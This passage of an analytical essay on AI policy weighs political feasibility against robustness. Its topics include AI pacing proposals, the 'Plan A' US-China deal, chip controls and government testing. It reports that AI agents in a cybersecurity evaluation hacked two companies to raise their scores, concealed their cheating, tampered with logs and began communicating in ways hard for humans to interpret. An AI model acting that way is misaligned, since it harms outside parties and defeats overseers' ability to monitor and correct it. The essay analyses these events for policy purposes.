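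Other goals help mainly in worlds that no strong camp expects. European governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, and CFG warns that AI could shrink this revenue in two ways. Work could move abroad, as when an American company's voice agents replace a local call centre, or income could shift from workers to companies, which often pay lower tax rates. CFG considers tax preparation critical in Takeoff but much less urgent in Plateau. If preparing costs 1 and saves 30 in a takeoff but nothing otherwise, a finance minister should do it only if the chance of a takeoff is above one in thirty. A minister who puts the chance at 2 percent will rationally refuse. Safety advocates put it much higher, but most of them are trying to prevent a disaster and don't lobby for tax reform.

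Preparation can also take longer than a politician's term. Permits and grid connections for new European power plants routinely take five to nine years, and CFG expects that reducing dependence on foreign suppliers will keep prices higher than in the United States or China. A government that starts now would have to defend higher bills at the next election, and the power station would open under a later government. AI makes this mismatch worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

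Finally, a goal may be on no camp's agenda, or too low on every agenda for anyone to pursue it. In the Delphi survey, for example, 45 percent of the experts named the lack of ways for citizens to take part as one of the most important gaps in European AI policy. But when they had to rank priorities, citizen participation came last, behind transparency, safety testing, controls on computing power and competition law. Some complained that ranking was hard because they valued many options equally, so participation may not have been far behind. Still, a camp that can press for only two demands at a time will drop its third, even if it supports it.

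Some evidence suggests that participation can work. CFG points to Taiwan, which used an online platform called Polis to seek consensus on 26 national issues and acted on about 80 percent of them. One Delphi respondent thought it was even more important to decide which institutions would receive the public's views. Without such an institution, no official is responsible for asking for the policy.

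### How quickly backing can change

In early 2026, the goal of slowing AI development seemed to have committed supporters but very little power behind it. That changed after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading accelerationist, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

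A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200, including senior executives, by the next (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

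Building tools to control the pace of AI is easier to support than a slowdown, because someone who thinks the tools will never be needed can still sign on. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that many possible futures will require the ability to control AI's pace, and that if governments and companies don't prepare, they will be unable to coordinate in time or will have to use much worse methods. This is a fairly strong argument from scenario robustness, although a government that has the tools may also use them when it shouldn't.

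On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed an AI slowdown. The plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company with employee-level access, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and coordinating with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies, which rarely agree, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

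On November 30, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). VandeHei and Allen report that Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day.

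Companies give up much less by making these statements than they would by slowing down. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everybody slowed down. A company in that position can sincerely ask for a law that binds its rivals while continuing to race until one passes.

Anthropic has accepted real but small delays. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 30 percent in six weeks and 9 percent in two weeks.

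### Opposition to the pacing proposals

Not everyone shared the companies' change of mind. By mid-September the technology industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In the conservative National Review, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". On the left, Noah calls Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

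People can object to who is proposing rules without objecting to the rules themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says all three of Amodei's September steps are potentially good ideas, but argues that the details all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf expects the embedded evaluators to fail because of pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills who works beside its staff for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from the same funders who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse.

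Public funding and a ban on moving straight to the company would address much of this objection, and Karpf's answer is government enforcement. An outside critic of the industry and the head of an AI company could therefore support fairly similar laws. But the goal now has a champion that many potential supporters distrust, which may hurt it more in some votes than having no champion.

The new support is also less reliable because it came so quickly. It took an accident and about four months for the largest companies to join safety advocates in asking for a slowdown. A year without accidents, or a Chinese model taking the lead, could reverse that just as fast. So far, the new support has produced statements and voluntary commitments but no laws.

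### Plan A

The most detailed case for a goal with uncertain support is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "plausible enough to aim for".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained its four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast:

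- buy time, by preventing AI from improving itself at explosive speed
- make AI research transparent, so that companies publish how they train their models while customers' conversations stay private
- spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders
- keep the arrangement reversible, by destroying data centres built under the deal if it collapses

The last principle addresses a problem the others create. Computing power would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down after several years, the countries could race with ten or a hundred times as much as before.

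Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of Plan A's text, explains how the two governments could check on each other without relying on trust. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow every new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the size of existing data centres would reveal where the old chips are. The project estimates that these methods would account for 98.5 percent of the old chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

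That decade is also one reason not to go too slowly. Another is that arms agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Cheaper chips and better methods would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on equipment too small to find. Under Plan A, the countries therefore raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and use systems at that level to work on alignment.

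Astral Codex Ten argues that accelerationists should like this slowdown because it still brings faster progress than most of them expect. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend. An accelerationist who believed these forecasts might well accept the slowdown, but one who expects ordinary growth will see inspectors, chip licences and published trade secrets, and has no reason to count the 85 percent growth as a concession.

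The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent. The schedule is part of the difficulty, because Kokotajlo's median date for AI to automate all AI research is the end of 2028, and the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks inspections solve the wrong problem. To attract China, Plan A offers it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment". If China would sign only if the American lead were less than six months, and the United States only if it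 were more than a year, no inspection system could produce a deal. Nobody yet knows either country's actual limit, and fear of a disaster could change both.

Part of the project's answer is to have a plan ready. Astral Codex Ten cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan at that point shapes what follows. The events of July partly support this, since the letter appeared within a week of the disclosure. Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow both.

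### Reasons to doubt that these goals are robust

A goal may also lack support because it isn't as robust as its advocates think. CFG asks whether each option would strengthen Europe's position, and some of the Delphi experts reject that measure. One wanted Europe to leave "the AI race mentality" and ask what its citizens need, which might not involve AI. Another saw no reason why a large European AI company would treat citizens better than an American one, since it would face the same competition. In these experts' view, unified capital markets could produce such a company and succeed by CFG's measure in all five futures without making anyone better off.

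The tax goal looks robust partly because it is vague. CFG recommends developing plans, which would help a government in almost any future. It acknowledges that raising corporate taxes may drive companies away, that taxing AI could slow its adoption, and that protecting human jobs would lower growth. Any of these policies could do harm in a Plateau, so a finance minister who supports the goal would still have to rely on a forecast when choosing the tax.

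CFG's options also depend on each other, and it warns that carrying out part of the package may not deliver part of the results. For instance, a threat to withhold chipmaking equipment is not credible if the other side can cut off Europe's energy. But the staff scored the options one at a time, and CFG concedes that its method does not capture these links. If governments adopt the chip policy, which has middling tractability, but not energy independence, which has low tractability, the chip policy may fail in the arms race for which CFG considers it most valuable.

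Plan A has trouble both if progress is slow and if the deal collapses. If progress is slow, it would be worse than doing nothing, because companies would have given up their research secrets, and governments would have built an inspection system, to stop an explosion that was never coming. Astral Codex Ten says that in this case "none of this really matters one way or the other", which seems too relaxed. If the deal collapses, the plan depends entirely on destroying the new data centres, but a government that has just decided to race would have strong reason to protect its own.

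Even if Plan A goes ahead, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent and calls it "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The case for Plan A is an argument from regret: it holds that every alternative is worse, not that the result would be acceptable. Someone who thinks the alternatives carry a 2 percent risk would reject Plan A by the same reasoning.

The reply *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates objections that the plan would fail by its authors' standards from objections that it would destroy things the critic personally values. The project could answer the first kind with better evidence or a better design, but the second kind would remain even if every forecast in *AI 2040* came true.

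## How political support should count when goals are chosen

Political support can seem like part of robustness, because a law that never passes does no good in any world, and a law that the next Congress repeals may help for only a year or two. On this view, a goal nobody will adopt cannot be robust, just as a flood barrier that no government will ever build would hardly count as robust.

This objection is right that support should affect which goals people pursue. But we can take support into account without treating it as a sign of how well a goal works. Suppose that goals X and Y have these chances of adoption and would be worth this much if a government adopted them:

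| | Chance of adoption | Worth in a mild world | Worth in a severe world | Expected contribution, mild | Expected contribution, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y | 10% | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

Once in force, Y does at least as well as X in both worlds. Weighted by the chance of adoption, X contributes more in the mild world and Y contributes more in the severe one. Someone who wants the highest expected total should pursue Y if the chance of the severe world is above about 42 percent. X is the choice under the best-worst-case rule, because its lowest contribution is 0.9 and Y's is 0.1. Y is the choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 0.8 and X's is 1.1.

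Political support multiplies a goal's value but does not show what that value is. X could have a 90 percent chance of adoption whether it were worth 5 or −5, and if it were harmful, its popularity would increase the expected harm. It also helps to report value and support separately, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it scored its options for Europe. An expected contribution of 0.1 could come from a good goal with few supporters, which needs advocates, or from a popular goal that does almost nothing, which needs a redesign.

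Repeal works the same way. If there were an even chance that Congress would repeal Y before it did any good, Y's contributions would fall to 0.05 and 1, and Y would be the better choice only if the severe world were more than about 89 percent likely.

Compliance is harder to separate from value. If companies hate law Y and half of them evade it, Y might be worth 10 in the severe world instead of 20. Whoever scores the law should assume a realistic level of compliance, but this is no reason to add points for popularity.

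### Whose feasibility, and when

Philosophers who write about political feasibility have mostly treated it as a yes-or-no matter. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that this makes the idea almost useless in politics, because very few proposals have no chance at all. She prefers a scale on which the feasibility of an outcome *O* is

P(*O* | the best available action),

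or the probability of getting the outcome if somebody takes the action most likely to produce it. On this account, feasibility is "independent of both desirability and risk", and a goal with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if it would do enough good. Only a goal with no chance is never worth pursuing.

The probability is conditional on the person trying, so other people's reluctance makes a goal less feasible for you, but your own does not. A president therefore can't call a law infeasible because he intends to veto it, though an advocacy group can fairly count his veto as an obstacle. The head of an AI company can say that one company can't feasibly bring about a worldwide pause, but he can't call pausing his own company's training infeasible because he would rather not do it.

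Feasibility also depends on which institution acts. While Congress was deadlocked, American states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026).

Lawford-Smith calls existing economic systems, institutions and cultures "soft constraints", because they make some reforms less likely to succeed without ruling them out. People can weaken these constraints over time, for example by recruiting supporters for a law that doesn't yet have the votes. If two years of advocacy would raise Y's chance from 10 to 30 percent, its contribution in the severe world would rise from 2 to 6, provided the severe world took longer than two years to arrive.

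### Support that arrives with an accident

Political support can also depend on which world comes about. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready and the politics are favourable at the same time. These moments, called "policy windows", tend to close quickly. A visible AI accident could open one, and such an accident is presumably more likely in a severe world than in a mild one.

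Suppose an accident would raise Y's chance of adoption to 60 percent in the severe world, while it stayed at 10 percent in the mild one. If the two worlds are equally likely, Y's expected contribution is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6.05. Multiplying Y's average chance (35 percent) by its average worth (10.5) gives only about 3.7. An analyst who uses a single feasibility figure for every world will underrate goals that would gain support when people needed them.

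But the support may come too late. If the accident did most of the damage, leaving Y worth only 2, a 60 percent chance of adopting Y afterward would contribute 1.2. That is less than Y contributes with a 10 percent chance of being in force before the accident.

Past accidents have had different effects. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed American nuclear regulation but produced no treaty. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to two international conventions within five months. Its fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft them. A shock can also create support for going faster. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress put billions into education, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, according to the essay *Warning shots*.

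Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks many safety advocates are relying on an accident to persuade people. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that people will recognise such an event as a warning only if somebody has already explained the danger to them.

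The break-in at Hugging Face partly tested this. Chris Painter, president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 took part in the attack (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Unlike in Elmore's example, the cause was fairly clear, and OpenAI had admitted it.

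Even so, people drew different conclusions from the accident. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would set security standards. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive site Common Dreams, asked for limits on what agents may do, compulsory incident reports and independent evaluation. The argument about China also continued. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

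Another essay titled *Warning shots*, in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will act on AI without a catastrophe once they realise that it could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first detonation, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted complete disarmament. The comparison is not very encouraging, since both countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

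A policy window can also open too early. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argues that the 2022 window opened before most of the truly harmful large-scale capabilities existed, so legislators were trying to regulate technology that nobody had built. They had political support for a law but no evidence about what it should require.

### Building coalitions or arguing openly

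Advocates have to decide how far to work with existing political support and how far to try to change it. Arnold and Toner favour starting with common ground. They list five goals that the safety and ethics camps could each support for their own reasons: expertise in government, better ways to measure AI, outside audits, disclosure and clear rules on liability. They think the feud between the camps mainly helps technology lobbyists. *Nonpartisan AI safety* borrows a similar idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who recommends pulling a polarised debate sideways, in a direction that nobody is resisting.

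Leicht goes further and wants safety advocates and accelerationists to stop treating victory over each other as a main goal. He calls the public statement against superintelligence "divisive". If he is right, open campaigning for Y can make X harder to pass.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks advocates should say exactly what they fear. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) describes a dinner where other guests dared to tell an elected official only about modest dangers, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares considers cautious messages useless at best, because they draw attention away from the real problem, and possibly harmful, because listeners can tell that the speaker is holding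 something back.

Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 disagreed about why it was vetoed. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation that would protect big companies, because anyone who expected human extinction would ask for more than annual reports. He admits the evidence fits both views. But SB 1047 asked for much more than reports, so opponents could have understood its purpose and still disliked it.

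His better evidence is the response to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national-security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. The friend was somewhat impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that success with frankness in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

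By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for limits on AI development. This fits Soares's view that people were ready to hear the argument, but it also fits the view that an accident persuaded them. Some advocates are campaigning without waiting to learn which view is right. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

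Whether frankness is worth the risk depends on how bad the future might be. Suppose that campaigning for Y raises its chance from 10 to 20 percent but scares away some of X's supporters, so that X's chance falls from 90 to 50 percent. If the benefits of the two goals add up, the campaign loses 0.3 in the mild world and gains 1.6 in the severe one, so it is worthwhile if the severe world is more than about 16 percent likely. If the campaign makes Y sound extreme and wins it no support, it loses 0.4 in both worlds. Nobody has measured these effects in AI policy, and Leicht and Soares disagree partly about their size.

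The same people can sometimes support modest measures and also argue for stronger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo signed the joint statement with the *AI as Normal Technology* team, and eight months later his group called for far more in Plan A. An advocate who supports a modest law while saying openly that it is not enough avoids the dishonesty that worries Soares, but may still provoke the distrust that worries Leicht.

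### Public evaluation capacity

This goal can mean money for government testers, protection from political interference, or a requirement that someone act on the testers' findings. The money has broad support. FedScoop reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, favours giving the federal testing centre more resources, and that Representative Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million a year. Safety advocates want warnings about dangerous models, and ethics advocates want regulators who do not have to rely on companies for facts. Hawks value the centre's checks on foreign systems, which are still part of its mandate according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the administration's new name for the centre.

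Yet the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

More money would not fix all of this. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government blocked them, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. A House bill would write the centre's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that a procedural rule allows. That would probably be enough if AI progress is slow, but in a takeoff the testers might find a serious danger that nobody would be required to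 act on.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger body meant to be "robust to a range of possible timelines". A smaller change, a legal right to publish, would cost almost nothing and could matter more than another $10 million, but the president whose administration stopped the reports would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

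### Frontier-developer transparency

The version to check here would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 does. Safety groups, unions and Anthropic supported that law for only partly overlapping reasons. The July break-in strengthened the case for incident reports. At the Senate hearing, Democrat Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents there are because companies may never report them.

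Disclosure is least effective if AI systems hide what they do from their developers, since a company can report only what it knows. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways humans could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn said they had begun to do so 12 months earlier.

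The law that passed, SB 53, therefore provides only part of what is needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify", but SB 53 does not require outside audits to verify developers' records. Its definition of an incident also did not cover the hack. Legislators could probably fix the definition without losing many supporters. An audit requirement would be harder to pass, but audits matter most if a developer's own records are wrong.

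### Chip export controls

Controls on selling advanced chips to China are already in force, so their supporters have less need to show that they are feasible. Hawks and safety advocates both support them, partly because each group has its own use for the American lead. Support for these controls does not imply support for every use of the same legal powers. The Commerce Department also used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and a senator who wants to keep chips out of China may not want officials deciding which American models the public can use.

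If progress is so slow that a lead in computing power is never decisive, export controls on chips do little good and still cost American companies sales. In a race, the controls could also backfire by speeding up China's own chip production.

For safety advocates, the current version of the controls also fails if the United States uses its lead to go faster. A version that reserved some of the lead for safety work would be much harder to pass, and another accident might not help. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Ernst and Gary Peters, a Democrat, both warned about the United States slowing down while China did not. An accident could therefore increase support for the controls without making the United States any more likely to use its lead for caution.
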